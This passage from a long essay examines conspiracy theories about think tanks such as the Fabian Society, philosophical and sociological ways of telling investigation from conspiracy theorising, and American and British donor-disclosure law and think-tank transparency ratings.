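The theory spread widely in Britain after August 2025, when the Court of Appeal allowed asylum seekers to stay in a hotel in Epping, near London. Social media users discovered that the senior judge, Lord Justice Bean, had chaired the Fabian Society for a year. One barrister reported him to the body that investigates judges' conduct, arguing that he should have stepped aside. Pollard pointed out in *The truth about the Fabian Society* that nobody had objected to the original judge, a former Conservative parliamentary candidate. Pollard had worked under Bean at the Society in the 1990s and admired him, so he was not a neutral source, but the comparison is fair. The two other appeal judges also agreed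 with the ruling.

People then presented it as a revelation that more than half the cabinet were Fabians, though the Society advertises facts like this on its website. The membership lists are also a poor guide to loyalty. *Inside the Fabian Society* (Green, 2026) reported that the Society counts every Labour prime minister from MacDonald to Andy Burnham as a member. MacDonald, however, had quit the Society 24 years before he took office.

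In July 2026 Rupert Lowe, an MP who leads the Restore Britain party, said that the Fabian Society had "eugenicism" embedded in it and wanted to "destroy all good and create a dependency culture". A former Fabian quoted him in The Telegraph's *This is the awful truth about the Fabian Society* (2026) and described this as one of the most bizarre conspiracy theories on the right. Lowe also discussed the Fabians on Joe Rogan's podcast. After listening, the American doctor Robert Malone blamed them for the "new world order" in *The Fabian Society* (2026).

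Many early Fabians did support eugenics, the idea of improving the population by controlling who has children. Joe Dromey, the Society's general secretary, has acknowledged parts of its history "which we're not proud of". But Lowe was wrong to treat the views of long-dead members as the Society's present aims.

American interest in the Fabian Society had also surged earlier, in 2018. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction asked why anyone would single out such a moderate group, and found part of the answer on white supremacist websites.

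### The Society's answer

The Society's two new co-chairs replied in *Are you already thinking like a Fabian?*, published on the Labour news site LabourList in August 2026. They dismissed the "crank conspiracy theorists" who imagined a "shadowy elite pulling the strings", and described a membership organisation open to anyone who shares its values. The Society also says that it has no collective positions and that its authors speak only for themselves.

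But the co-chairs also wrote that the Society had incubated many of the ideas in Labour's 2024 manifesto and was "again crucial for shaping what comes next". Like Atlas, the Society has reason to advertise its influence, and conspiracy theorists can quote what it says. The co-chairs' reply would have been stronger if they had named some Fabian proposals that Labour governments ignored.

The Society gives more practical answers about money. According to the Fabian Society's *Accountability* page, members elect the executive every two years and approve audited accounts. Funders may comment on drafts but cannot decide what they say. The Society must declare to the Electoral Commission any payment of more than £7,500 towards a project that promotes policies for Labour to adopt. It also calls itself "entirely independent" of Labour. LabourList's *The Labour ecosystem is thriving* (2026) describes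 it as the only think tank formally affiliated to the party, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the claim refers to editorial control.

The World Socialist Movement, which opposes gradual reform, put the Society's membership at 6,000 in June 2026, with five MPs on the executive. It called the Society "a career path and training ground for the soft-left". Will Dunn attended the January 2026 conference, and his account in *The only conspiracy at the Fabian Society conference* (2026) fits that description. Senior Labour figures gave speeches in London's Guildhall. Dunn joked that the only credible plot in the building was the one the audience was waiting to hear about, which was whether Burnham would try to return to Parliament and challenge Keir Starmer, then prime minister.

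Dromey says the Society takes no side in leadership contests, but its members can. Those who are not already in the Labour Party become affiliated supporters with voting rights when they join the Society, and Pollard put the price of membership at £5.90 a month.

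## Telling an investigation from a conspiracy theory

Rose Martin, in *Fabian Freeway*, and the Californian officials who followed campaign money through layers of nonprofits both gathered names, dates and connections, and concluded that influential people had hidden something from the public. Only the officials had good grounds for that conclusion. It is hard to turn this difference into a rule, and philosophers, historians and sociologists have been trying since the 1940s.

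### Popper, Hofstadter and the philosophers

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the belief that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted and planned it. He objected that much of what happens in a society is unintended. Big Think gives the example of a house buyer, who doesn't want prices to rise but pushes them up slightly by adding to demand. Someone who overlooks such effects will look for someone to blame whenever prices rise. Popper accepted that people conspire but thought they seldom get what they planned. Even if the think tanks around Tufton Street did plan Liz Truss's mini-budget, they can hardly have planned the fall in the pound.

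Charles Pigden, a philosopher who answered Popper in the 1990s, thought Popper had refuted a view that almost nobody holds, that plots explain everything. A person can believe that Nixon's aides plotted to cover up the Watergate burglary without holding that view. Pigden also pointed out that a court can convict people of conspiracy even when the judge refused their bribe and the witnesses would not be intimidated, so plots could be common even if most of them fail.

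The historian Richard Hofstadter was more interested in the accusers. In *The Paranoid Style in American Politics* (1964), he described an angry, suspicious way of thinking whose targets had at different times been Masons, Jesuits, international bankers and munitions makers. He wrote during Barry Goldwater's presidential campaign, when the John Birch Society was at its height, but said the style was not necessarily right-wing. In a passage quoted in History News Network's *Paranoia Crept into American Political Life a Long Time Ago*, he was interested in paranoid language from "more or less normal people", not in diagnosing anyone. He also noticed that such writers often pile up accurate facts and then leap to a conclusion the facts don't support, which describes Martin's book well.

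Malik (2024), in *On the legacy of the paranoid style in American politics*, calls Hofstadter brilliant but often wrong. One difficulty is that style is a poor guide to truth, because a furious pamphlet can be right about who paid whom when a calm book with 60 pages of endnotes is wrong.

Brian Keeley, an American philosopher, looked for the fault in the theories themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he proposed five criteria for separating warranted theories from unwarranted ones, then admitted that they were inadequate. His argument about spreading distrust has held up better. When an inquiry finds no plot, a believer can keep the theory only by supposing that the investigators were fooled or took part, and must then suppose the same of the journalists who check the inquiry. For example, two other judges agreed with Lord Justice Bean in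 the Epping case, so someone who claims that he decided it as a Fabian has to include them in the plot or explain why they would have ruled the same way without one. Each added supposition makes the theory less likely, and eventually the believer has rejected most of the sources people rely on for their other beliefs. But large institutions do sometimes deceive the public for decades, so Keeley's argument gives a reason to doubt a theory without proving it false.

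The British philosopher Quassim Cassam argued in 2019 that the main function of Conspiracy Theories is to promote a political agenda. He used capitals to distinguish these theories, which he considered speculative and amateurish, from ordinary claims that some people conspired. His account helps explain why antisemitic writers kept finding new uses for the Fabians. It is less useful for judging a new accusation, because a claim can be both propaganda and true. Senate Democrats released *Captured Courts* during a fight for control of the Senate, but they were right that anonymous donors had paid for confirmation campaigns.

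Pigden, Keeley and the philosopher M R. X. Dentith are particularists, meaning they hold that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Generalists think that conspiracy theories are irrational as a class. Dentith and Tsapos take this definition of generalism from a 2010 paper by Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor. In *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2022), Hagen describes particularism as dominant in the field. A particularist can still be wary. In *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022), Dentith argues that certain features of some theories justify suspicion.

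Others doubt that the two camps really disagree. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Is there anything wrong with “conspiracy theories”?*, want philosophers to drop both labels, and Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, call the present dispute "merely verbal". They have a strong case. If "conspiracy theory" means any claim that people plotted in secret, then the Watergate reporters had one that needed checking. If it means an explanation whose defenders reinterpret the evidence against it to fit, then every conspiracy theory is faulty by definition. But critics can show that a particular accusation meets this second definition only by examining its evidence.

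### Power without a plot

Sociologists have studied elites since the 1950s without assuming that anyone was plotting. Floyd Hunter used systematic interviews to find out who ran Atlanta, and C. Wright Mills extended the approach to the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956). Their successors call the field power-structure research. Domhoff, a sociologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, describes it as an attempt to map the networks of people and institutions that "run the show".

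In *There Are No Conspiracies*, Domhoff explains how investigating elite influence differs from conspiracy theorizing, though the two can sound similar. He thinks the people at the top hold visible positions and want ordinary things, such as profits and re-election. Conspiracy theorists attribute stranger aims to them, such as a world government. He also finds that leaders make foolish mistakes because of their backgrounds and jobs. When such a mistake becomes public, as at the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, conspiracy theorists reply that the leaders failed on purpose.

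Domhoff's example is the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy forum that many theorists place at the centre of the plot. It has nearly 3,000 members, publishes annual reports and opens its historical archives to researchers. He thinks it has some power, and has written about how it helped reshape the world economy after the Second World War. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez took a similar approach when they tallied the Koch network's budgets and traced its directors' careers. They concluded that the network had a great deal of power, and their case relied on almost nothing secret.

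Domhoff goes too far when he says that no conspiracy theory is credible on any issue. On the same page he describes how Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and funded Nicaraguan rebels in defiance of Congress. He sets such cases apart because senior officials authorised them and no "shadow government" was involved. That distinction matters for a theory about who holds power, but the scheme was still secret, coordinated and illegal. He also argues that secret plans in the United States always come out, but the only possible evidence for this is the plans that have come out.

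### Five tests

Together, these accounts suggest five tests of how well an accusation against an ideas network is supported. An accusation that fails them may still be true.

Documents count for more than inference because a bank transfer, an email or sworn testimony records what somebody did, while a friendship or a shared phrase can be explained in many ways. Inference can still be a good way to start an investigation. CNN's reporters used it to trace Barre Seid's gift, and other newsrooms confirmed the gift from documents.

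An accuser should also say who did what and how it changed the result. "Donors captured the Supreme Court" is only a slogan until somebody adds that donors paid for advertisements, that the advertisements persuaded particular senators, and that those senators' votes decided the confirmations. Opponents can then check each step.

Evidence must be able to disprove the claim. Someone who believes a think tank writes whatever its funders want should be willing to look for reports that annoyed the funders, and to reconsider if there are many. If she would dismiss those reports as camouflage, no evidence could change her mind.

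Good investigators also consider rival explanations, such as shared beliefs, party control, hiring from a small circle of friends, or luck. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, for example, allowed for party control and union strength before linking Americans for Prosperity to anti-union laws.

Finally, the accuser should apply the same standard to her own side. Anyone who finds the Koch seminars sinister because rich people meet there in private ought to feel the same about the Democracy Alliance. Few people do this without help, so it helps to read the accuser's opponents too.

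### What a link to a donor is worth

Accusers often offer a funding link as evidence of coordination. A calculation with invented figures shows how little this can prove. Suppose one donor funds 60% of the organisations in a field, and a journalist suspects that some of them are secretly coordinating. She picks one and looks for a link to the donor. Even without any coordination, she has a 60% chance of finding one. Suppose coordination would raise that chance to 90%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of the two chances:

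new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = old odds × 1.5

If she first gave coordination a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, finding a link raises it only to about 14%. If she finds no link, she should multiply the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, and the chance falls to under 3%. In a field with one dominant donor, finding no link is therefore stronger evidence against coordination than finding a link is for it.

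Ten links are weaker evidence than multiplying by 1.5 for each would suggest, because the links are not independent. Groups that work on the same subject in the same city tend to attract the same funders anyway. Selection weakens the evidence further. If the journalist checks 100 groups and publishes a chart of only those with links, her readers learn almost nothing about coordination, because about 60 groups would have appeared on it even without coordination.

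An email in which the donor told grantees what to say would be much stronger evidence. Suppose an investigator had a 20% chance of finding such an email if the groups were coordinating, and a 1% chance if they were not, perhaps because of a forgery or a misunderstanding. Finding one would multiply the odds of coordination by 20.

### How long a secret can last

The argument that large plots always leak has a mathematical version. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed this formula for the chance that a conspiracy has come to light:

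L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

- L is the probability that at least one insider has exposed the secret by time t.
- t is the number of years since the conspiracy began.
- N is the number of people who know the secret, which stays constant in this version.
- p is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident.
- exp is the exponential function, which turns a yearly rate of leaks into a probability over many years.

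If each of N people has a chance p of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance that all of them keep quiet that year is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this last figure as a constant rate, as statisticians do for rare, independent events, and uses it to calculate the chance of reaching year t without a leak. He assumes that a single leak ends the conspiracy.

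Grimes estimated p, the chance per person per year of exposing a secret, from three scandals that insiders had exposed. They were the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that by the time each scandal broke, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. He deliberately overestimated how many people knew, which lowers the estimate of p. For the surveillance programme, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff. The estimates were about 4 in a million for the surveillance and Tuskegee cases and 245 in a million for the FBI, and he used the lowest.

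Over 50 years, the formula gives these chances of exposure:

| People who know | With p at 4 in a million | With p at 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 18% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | 86% | Over 99% |

Grimes wanted to show that famous hoax theories are impossible in practice. He estimated that if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known the moon landings were fake, the secret would have had a 95% chance of coming out within four years.

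Within days of publication, readers found a mistake in the versions of the model where the number of conspirators shrinks as they die or leave. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had put a changing rate into a formula for a fixed one. As a result, some of his graphs showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the term in the exponent with an integral that adds up the changing rate over time. He had originally written that a one-off plot by people with an average age of 40 would pass a 5% chance of exposure at around 650 participants, and he changed this to around 1,328 within ten years. The results for a constant number of people, including those in the table, did not change.

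Other commenters doubted most of what remained. Martin Robbins objected that nobody could estimate a general value of p from three cases when the value for one was more than 50 times the values for the others. The economist Richard Tol agreed that there were too few observations, and added that statisticians had published the correct mathematics decades earlier. The journal's editor replied that applying it to conspiracy theories was new and that Grimes had used the most cautious of his estimates. This is a fair defence of the moon-landing result, which would hold even with a large error in p. For a group of 100, such an error would change the result greatly, as the table shows. Grimes also concedes that p could be too high because he could study only exposed conspiracies.

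The model is a poor guide to ideas networks because it describes a secret that one leak destroys, and most of what these networks do is public. The Fabians printed their election tactics, and Richard Fink published his strategy in a magazine. Even when networks have secrets, a leak seldom stops them. The Koch seminars continued after a recording came out in 2011 and a schedule of meetings in 2014. Only a few people need to know the name of an anonymous donor, and under the model's formula a secret shared by so few has a good chance of lasting a lifetime. The model therefore counts against a hidden plan shared by thousands of Fabians or Federalist Society members, but it cannot rule out a hidden payment.

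### *Democracy in Chains*

After Jane Mayer traced the Koch donors' payments, Nancy MacLean, a historian at Duke University, claimed to have found the idea behind them. Her book *Democracy in Chains* (2017) tells the story of James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel Prize in economics. He helped found public choice, a school of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. Public choice has done much to spread the idea of regulatory capture.

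MacLean argued that Buchanan built his school of thought in reaction to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. In her account, he then helped Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, write a constitution that protected the rich from the voters. She also argued that Charles Koch found in Buchanan's work the strategy that the American right has used ever since to restrict democracy.

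Libertarians attacked the book at once, and two political scientists from the other side of politics soon joined them. Farrell and Teles (2017), in *Even the intellectual left is drawn to conspiracy theories about the right*, wrote that they would have loved to read a good critical history of public choice, and they followed with a longer essay in the Boston Review. MacLean defended herself in an interview, Perry's *Nancy MacLean Responds to Her Critics* (2017).

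MacLean worked through Buchanan's unsorted papers at George Mason University and found correspondence with Koch that other historians had not used, but some of her largest claims go beyond what the papers contain. Her preface gives Buchanan's thoughts in italics and in the first person, including a vow to fight. Michael Munger, a political scientist at Duke and a friend of Buchanan, looked up the founding papers of Buchanan's centre at the University of Virginia and found no such words. MacLean had not used quotation marks or cited a source, so she did not forge a quotation, but many readers must have taken the passage for one.

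MacLean's reading of Koch's 1997 speech is a more serious problem, because it is her main evidence that he adopted Buchanan's strategy. Koch praised a "technology" and a "framework" that his allies had failed to use, and MacLean took him to mean Buchanan's ideas. In the Boston Review, Farrell and Teles agreed with the libertarian historian Brian Doherty that Koch meant market principles and his own theory of management. Koch mentions Buchanan twice in the speech, in passing, to support his view that theoretical economics achieves little.

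MacLean also changed the meaning of a sentence by the economist Tyler Cowen by cutting it short. She quoted him as writing that weaker checks and balances would raise the chance of a very good outcome, but left out that they would also raise the chance of a very bad one.

MacLean says how Buchanan could have influenced events, which makes her case much stronger than Martin's. She argues that he gave advice and powerful people took it, but she often does not show that the advice led to the result. In Chile he gave lectures, and the finance minister held a lunch for him. He recommended requiring large majorities to approve spending, but the constitution did not include that rule, as MacLean acknowledges. She called the country's unusual electoral system "clearly the fruit of Buchanan's counsel", but Farrell and Teles found that the works she cited for this never mention him. She told Perry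 that Buchanan had gone to Chile to advise on the constitution, and that she had quoted a pro-government newspaper on his advice and his letter thanking a senior official. This is damaging to Buchanan because it shows that he was willing to help a dictatorship, but it does not show that the dictatorship used his advice.

The American case has the same gap. Buchanan wrote a paper for the Cato Institute on how opponents of Social Security, the state pension, might divide its supporters. MacLean told Perry that Buchanan had proposed misleading the public and that Cato and the wider movement had since followed his strategy. Farrell and Teles thought the paper banal and doubted that a competent political strategist would have learned much from it. MacLean says a Cato "battle plan" put the strategy into practice, but that plan names several experts and doesn't mention Buchanan.

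Most of these claims could be proved wrong, and critics showed weaknesses in them by reading MacLean's sources. At a few points, though, she protected her thesis from the evidence. When Buchanan wrote that he wanted to preserve "a social order built on individual liberty", she treated the phrase as code for the Southern way of life. When she found no later mention of Pinochet's Chile in his papers, she called it a "telling omission". Farrell and Teles suggest that he didn't mention Chile again because he didn't think he had made much difference there. If a document's plain meaning can be treated as a disguise and a missing document as a sign of guilt, nothing in the archive could count against her thesis.

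They also offer a rival explanation for Virginia, that Buchanan had learned from his teachers to distrust the state and was willing to take advantage of white Southern politics to promote his ideas. They accept that MacLean has compelling evidence that Buchanan supported privatising Virginia's schools when segregationists wanted the same thing, and that he must have known what it would mean. Munger defends Buchanan more warmly and quotes a 1984 letter to Arthur Seldon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, in which Buchanan worried that school vouchers might bring back segregation by race and class. The letter is poor evidence of what he thought in the 1950s, because the civil rights movement had since changed what respectable people would say.

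MacLean told Perry that two scholars had corrected her critics on *Brown*. One of them, writing on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2017), argued that she had never reduced Buchanan's motives to racism, because he also disliked the threat *Brown* posed to the states' control over voting, labour and environmental law. This reading makes her account more believable, but also closer to the rival account, in which Buchanan simply wanted a weaker government.

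MacLean does worst at applying the same standard to both sides. To Farrell and Teles, her shock at Buchanan's tactics seems misplaced, because the builders of the American welfare state also hid their aims and tried to make their victories permanent. President Roosevelt said he had paid for Social Security through a payroll tax so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Conservatives tell similar stories about George Soros, and both sides describe their opponents as carrying out a perfect plan while their own side muddles along.

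MacLean told Perry that many of her critics had taken money from the Koch foundation or related groups and that very few had disclosed it. Her complaint was reasonable, because readers deserved to know. Munger did list his Koch grants and his friendship with Buchanan. But Koch money is so common in this field that a link to it is weak evidence of a plot against her. Munger says the foundation had given considerable sums to Duke, MacLean's own employer. MacLean first described the attacks as coordinated, then told Perry she meant only that many of the critics had trained or worked at the institutions she wrote about, not that they had planned the attacks together. Carden, one of those critics, similarly explains that Buchanan's admirers read the same journals, attend the same conferences and follow one another online.

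Funding cannot explain why Farrell, who is on the left, criticized MacLean's book. In *My last word on Nancy MacLean*, Farrell (2018) says he bought the book because he expected good, serious history. The next day he suggested that Teles read it and consider writing a response if he shared Farrell's doubts. They decided to write together only after Teles had read it, and Vox paid them $350 in total. None of this excuses the abuse MacLean received. One commenter posted information about her home, and a Georgetown professor looked forward to Duke firing her. Farrell and Teles called that professor's attacks on her character disgraceful.

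Some historians were kinder to the book. Glickman (2017) called it a valuable contribution on a neglected part of the conservative movement. Others who shared MacLean's hostility to the movement thought she had misunderstood it. A commenter under Farrell's post quoted a review by Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics and a fierce critic of free-market thinkers. Mirowski wrote that there is an elaborate structure for recruiting and training such thinkers, and that scores of scholars had documented it for decades. He said MacLean had ignored their work and replaced the structure with two men in her account.

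She accepted one criticism, from the reviewer Sam Tanenhaus, that she did not always distinguish a movement, which declares its aims, from a conspiracy, which hides them. She told Perry that she had never called the network a conspiracy, and that it could not be one because it operated within the law. But Tanenhaus's objection was about secrecy, and she still maintained that an elite group of donors was hiding its final aims even from its own followers. Farrell and Teles wrote that it was "not entirely impossible" that she was right, because Koch's organisations hold many of the papers that could settle the matter and keep them closed to historians.

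## Disclosure laws and transparency ratings

Koch's organisations can keep their papers closed to historians, but they have less choice about publishing their accounts. Most American nonprofits must publish a yearly record of their income and spending, usually without their donors' names. Since 1958 the Supreme Court has ruled on when a government may demand those names. Three projects have graded think tanks on what they voluntarily reveal about their funding.

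### What American law makes public

The yearly record is a tax return called Form 990, which also shows what the best-paid staff earn. Private foundations file a version that names large donors, and other organisations sometimes point to their own returns as if those named donors too. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings companies and conservative state legislators together to write model bills, says on its website that it shares its tax documents with the public. When a newspaper asked its chief executive in 2021 whether those documents included all the funders, she dodged the question, according to the Center for Media and Democracy, a liberal watchdog.

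Other duties depend on what an organisation does.

| Activity | What the law makes public | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Congress for a client | The client, the bills and the fees | Usually, the client's own funders |
| Acting in the US on a foreign government's behalf | Payments, contacts with officials and materials handed out | Research that the government funds but does not direct |
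| Naming a candidate in a broadcast advertisement in the 60 days before a general election | The spending, and donors who gave for such advertisements | Donors who gave for general purposes |
| Testifying to a House committee | Government money, American or foreign, related to the hearing | Most private donors |

The Senate has no similar disclosure requirement for its witnesses, and many House witnesses ignore the House form, according to *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a January 2025 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that wants a less militarised foreign policy. Groups can also time their advertising to avoid disclosure rules. The Wesleyan Media Project found that One Nation, a conservative nonprofit that does not name its donors, aired advertisements more than 46,000 times in seven Senate races in 2024, then stopped on 4 September, just as the 60-day window before the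 election opened.

### The Supreme Court cases

In the 1950s Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, sued to ban the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organisation, because it had not registered with the state. He demanded the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP refused, and a state court fined it $100,000, worth over $1 million today, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026).

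The justices unanimously threw out the fine in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). They applied "the closest scrutiny", which meant Alabama needed an interest strong enough to justify scaring members away. The NAACP had shown that members lost jobs and faced threats when their names became known. Alabama only wanted to know whether the organisation should have registered, and a list of ordinary members would hardly help it find out.

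In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a rule, passed by Congress after Watergate, that required political committees to report the name of anyone who gave more than $100. The challengers included James Buckley, a conservative senator, and Eugene McCarthy, who had run for president as an opponent of the Vietnam War. The Court applied a test now called exacting scrutiny, which requires the information demanded to have a substantial relation to an important government interest. It found three such interests: telling voters where campaign money comes from, deterring corruption, and catching people who break the contribution limits. The Court also allowed a small party to claim an exemption if its donors would probably face threats or reprisals, and the Socialist Workers Party won one in Ohio in 1982.

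*Buckley* also limited the reporting of independent spending to messages that expressly urged people to vote for or against a candidate. Political consultants soon learned to write advertisements that attacked a candidate without mentioning voting. The Virginia group in the California case relied on the same distinction in state law.

Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it during the 2008 primaries without naming its donors. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that corporations could spend without limit on independent campaigning, but it upheld the disclosure requirements eight to one. The majority applied exacting scrutiny and held that the government could require disclosure even for advertisements that do not urge people to vote for or against a candidate. Citizens United had named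 its donors for years and could not point to any case of harassment.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, expected voters to find out quickly on the internet who was paying for campaigns. He did not account for a 2007 regulation that required a corporation running such advertisements to name only the donors who gave specifically to fund them. Donors avoided being named by not earmarking their gifts.

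*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) concerned a California rule that required every charity raising money in the state to give the state the names and addresses of its largest donors, in most cases those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. The state promised to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of these lists on its website. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a Koch-founded charity, and a conservative Christian law firm refused to comply, and showed that they and their supporters had received threats.

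The Court ruled for them by six votes to three. It held that exacting scrutiny also requires narrow tailoring, meaning that a government must not demand much more than it needs. California said it used the lists to detect fraud, but it collected tens of thousands a year and rarely used one to open an investigation. The majority struck down the requirement for all charities, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, objecting that most donors had shown no such fear and that the ruling put a "bull's-eye" on disclosure laws generally.

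The newest case concerns First Choice, a group of religious centres in New Jersey that counsel pregnant women against abortion. In 2023 the state's Democratic attorney general, Matthew Platkin, ordered it to produce 28 categories of documents, including the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of everyone who had donated by any means other than one particular webpage. He said he wanted to ask donors whether First Choice had misled them about its work, though his office had received no complaints about the group. First Choice sued in federal court, and lower courts told it to wait until a state court enforced the order.

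On 29 April 2026 the justices unanimously disagreed, holding that the demand did harm as soon as Platkin made it because cautious donors would stay away while it was pending. This gave First Choice standing, the right to bring a case. First Choice must still show that the demand was unconstitutional, which the Court did not decide. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association* (2026) welcomed the ruling as a successor to the foundation's own case. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) saw it as an obstacle to consumer protection. Both are partly right, since an official who suspects a charity of fraud may now have to defend a request for donor records in federal court before seeing any.

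Congress can therefore require much fuller disclosure of election money than it does, but requiring a think tank that stays out of elections to disclose its donors would be much harder to defend. The Quincy Institute wants Congress to make nonprofits that try to influence policy name every corporate and government donor above $10,000. Leaving out individuals would make such a law easier to defend in court, but the law would then miss donors such as Barre Seid.

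### Taxes, Congress and the states

Until 2018 the IRS collected the names of large donors to 501(c)(4)s and trade associations but did not publish them. The Trump administration stopped the collection, and a court in Montana ruled in 2019 that it had skipped the required public consultation. The Treasury then held a consultation and adopted the change as a formal regulation in May 2020. Officials said that they did not need the names to administer the tax code and that collecting them risked a leak. Critics replied that investigators would find it harder to spot illegal foreign money. The groups must still keep the names and supply them if the IRS asks. The change did not reduce the information available to voters, and a newer 501(c)(4) such as Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, could have kept its donors' names from the public under the old rule too.

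Democrats have tried since 2010 to pass the DISCLOSE Act, which would make groups that spend on elections name their large donors, including donors who give through intermediaries. The bill passed the House that year but fell one vote short of the 60 it needed to overcome Republican opposition in the Senate. In September 2022 the Senate blocked it again on a 49–49 vote. That version also covered advertising about judicial nominees, so it would have applied to the campaigns that Leonard Leo's allies ran.

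Many states have moved the other way. Arizona passed a law in 2018 that stops state agencies from collecting or releasing the names of nonprofits' donors, and roughly 20 states now have similar laws. Most of these laws don't affect campaign finance rules. In 2022 Arizona's voters approved, by nearly three to one, a measure that requires big campaign spenders to trace their money back through intermediaries to its original source. Americans for Prosperity sued to block it.

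### Britain

British law requires even less disclosure from think tanks. Many are charities, so they must publish accounts, and taxpayers add to their donations through tax relief. But openDemocracy, a news site that has investigated the sector, notes that no law requires a think tank to reveal its funders. The Lobbying Act of 2014 created a register for consultants whom clients pay to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants. The register doesn't cover staff who lobby for their own employer, so a think tank's director can usually press a minister to adopt a policy without registering. Stricter rules apply close to elections, when campaigners who spend above a set amount must report large donations.

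The *Who Funds You? Report 2023* (Tibbitt, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a think tank should register as a lobbyist if it takes more than about £85,000 from one source and approaches ministers or officials to promote policies that benefit that source. The rule would catch the most obvious conflicts. But somebody would have to decide which policies benefit a donor, which would be hard because some policies, such as tax cuts, benefit almost any rich donor.

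### The argument for privacy

The NAACP's members in Alabama are still the best example of why donors need privacy. They supported a lawful cause that their neighbours, employers and state government hated, and many would have left the organisation if the state had obtained its membership list. A promise of confidentiality would not have helped, because the people they feared included the officials asking for the list. The justices made this point in *First Choice* by asking whether Alabama could have won its case by promising to keep the names confidential.

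Donors to causes that are popular today may need the same protection later. In 2008 Brendan Eich, a software engineer, gave $1,000 to the campaign for Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage that a majority of California voters approved. The gift appeared in public records. Six years later, after opinion had changed, protests over the gift led him to resign as head of the software company Mozilla within two weeks of his appointment. His critics were exercising their right to free speech, but people who saw this happen might well decide not to give to anything controversial.

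Secrecy also makes people judge an argument on its merits. Rose Martin could dismiss any proposal by finding a Fabian behind it, and a public donor list makes such dismissals easier. Some donors also stay anonymous out of modesty or to avoid requests for money. Even On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), which criticises American secrecy, accepts that think tanks under authoritarian governments may have legitimate reasons to hide their funders.

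### The argument for disclosure

Few people have time to check a think tank's calculations, so they rely on knowing who is speaking. A reader who learns that a tobacco company paid for a study of cigarette taxes can read it more carefully or find another one. In a 2022 survey that the Quincy Institute cites, Americans who distrusted policy experts most often said they suspected a hidden agenda. The next most common reason was a lack of openness about funding. Researchers have also run experiments on how audiences respond when they learn who paid.

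Secrecy is most dangerous when it is one-sided. A donor can privately tell a senator that he gave millions to an anonymous group that helped her, and she can return the favour, all without voters knowing. Nobody can investigate such an exchange without knowing about the gift.

Disclosure can also protect a think tank from false accusations. When a think tank hides its donors, outsiders can't test its claim that its scholars are independent by comparing its reports with its funders' interests, so an honest institution looks the same as a bought one. Antonin Scalia, one of the Supreme Court's most conservative justices, added a moral argument in a 2010 case about people who had signed a petition, writing that requiring people to stand up in public for their political acts "fosters civic courage".

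The conflict between these two arguments depends largely on the size of the gift. Someone who gives $50 to an unpopular cause has much to fear from exposure and almost no power over policy, while Seid's $1.6 billion could change what a whole movement could do. A high disclosure threshold would protect most of the people the NAACP case was about. It would not protect a rich donor from death threats, so *Buckley*'s exemption for donors in real danger would still be needed. The Campaign Legal Center doubts that disclosure would be enough, because billionaires whose names are public can still drown out everybody else.

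Left and right have each argued for both donor privacy and disclosure. A civil rights group won the first privacy case, and a Koch charity won the most important recent one. The American Civil Liberties Union has been more consistent than most. It supported the Koch charity against California and, although it supports abortion rights, also backed the anti-abortion center First Choice, as WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears* reported. In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then Trump's secretary of state, asked think tanks that dealt with his department to publish their funding from foreign governments. The Biden administration dropped the request in 2023. The conservative Capital Research Center's *The 2025 Cheat Sheet* (2025) applies the label "dark money" to a liberal network managed by Arabella Advisors.

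### How the ratings work

Who Funds You? and Transparify rate organisations on what they publish about their own funding. Volunteers started Who Funds You? in Britain in 2012, openDemocracy ran it from 2022, and a cooperative took it over in 2025. Transparify, based in the country of Georgia, began rating think tanks around the world in 2013. The table combines the grades in Who Funds You?'s *Methodology* with the star ratings in Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2015* (2015).

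| Mark | Who Funds You? | Transparify |
|---|---|---|
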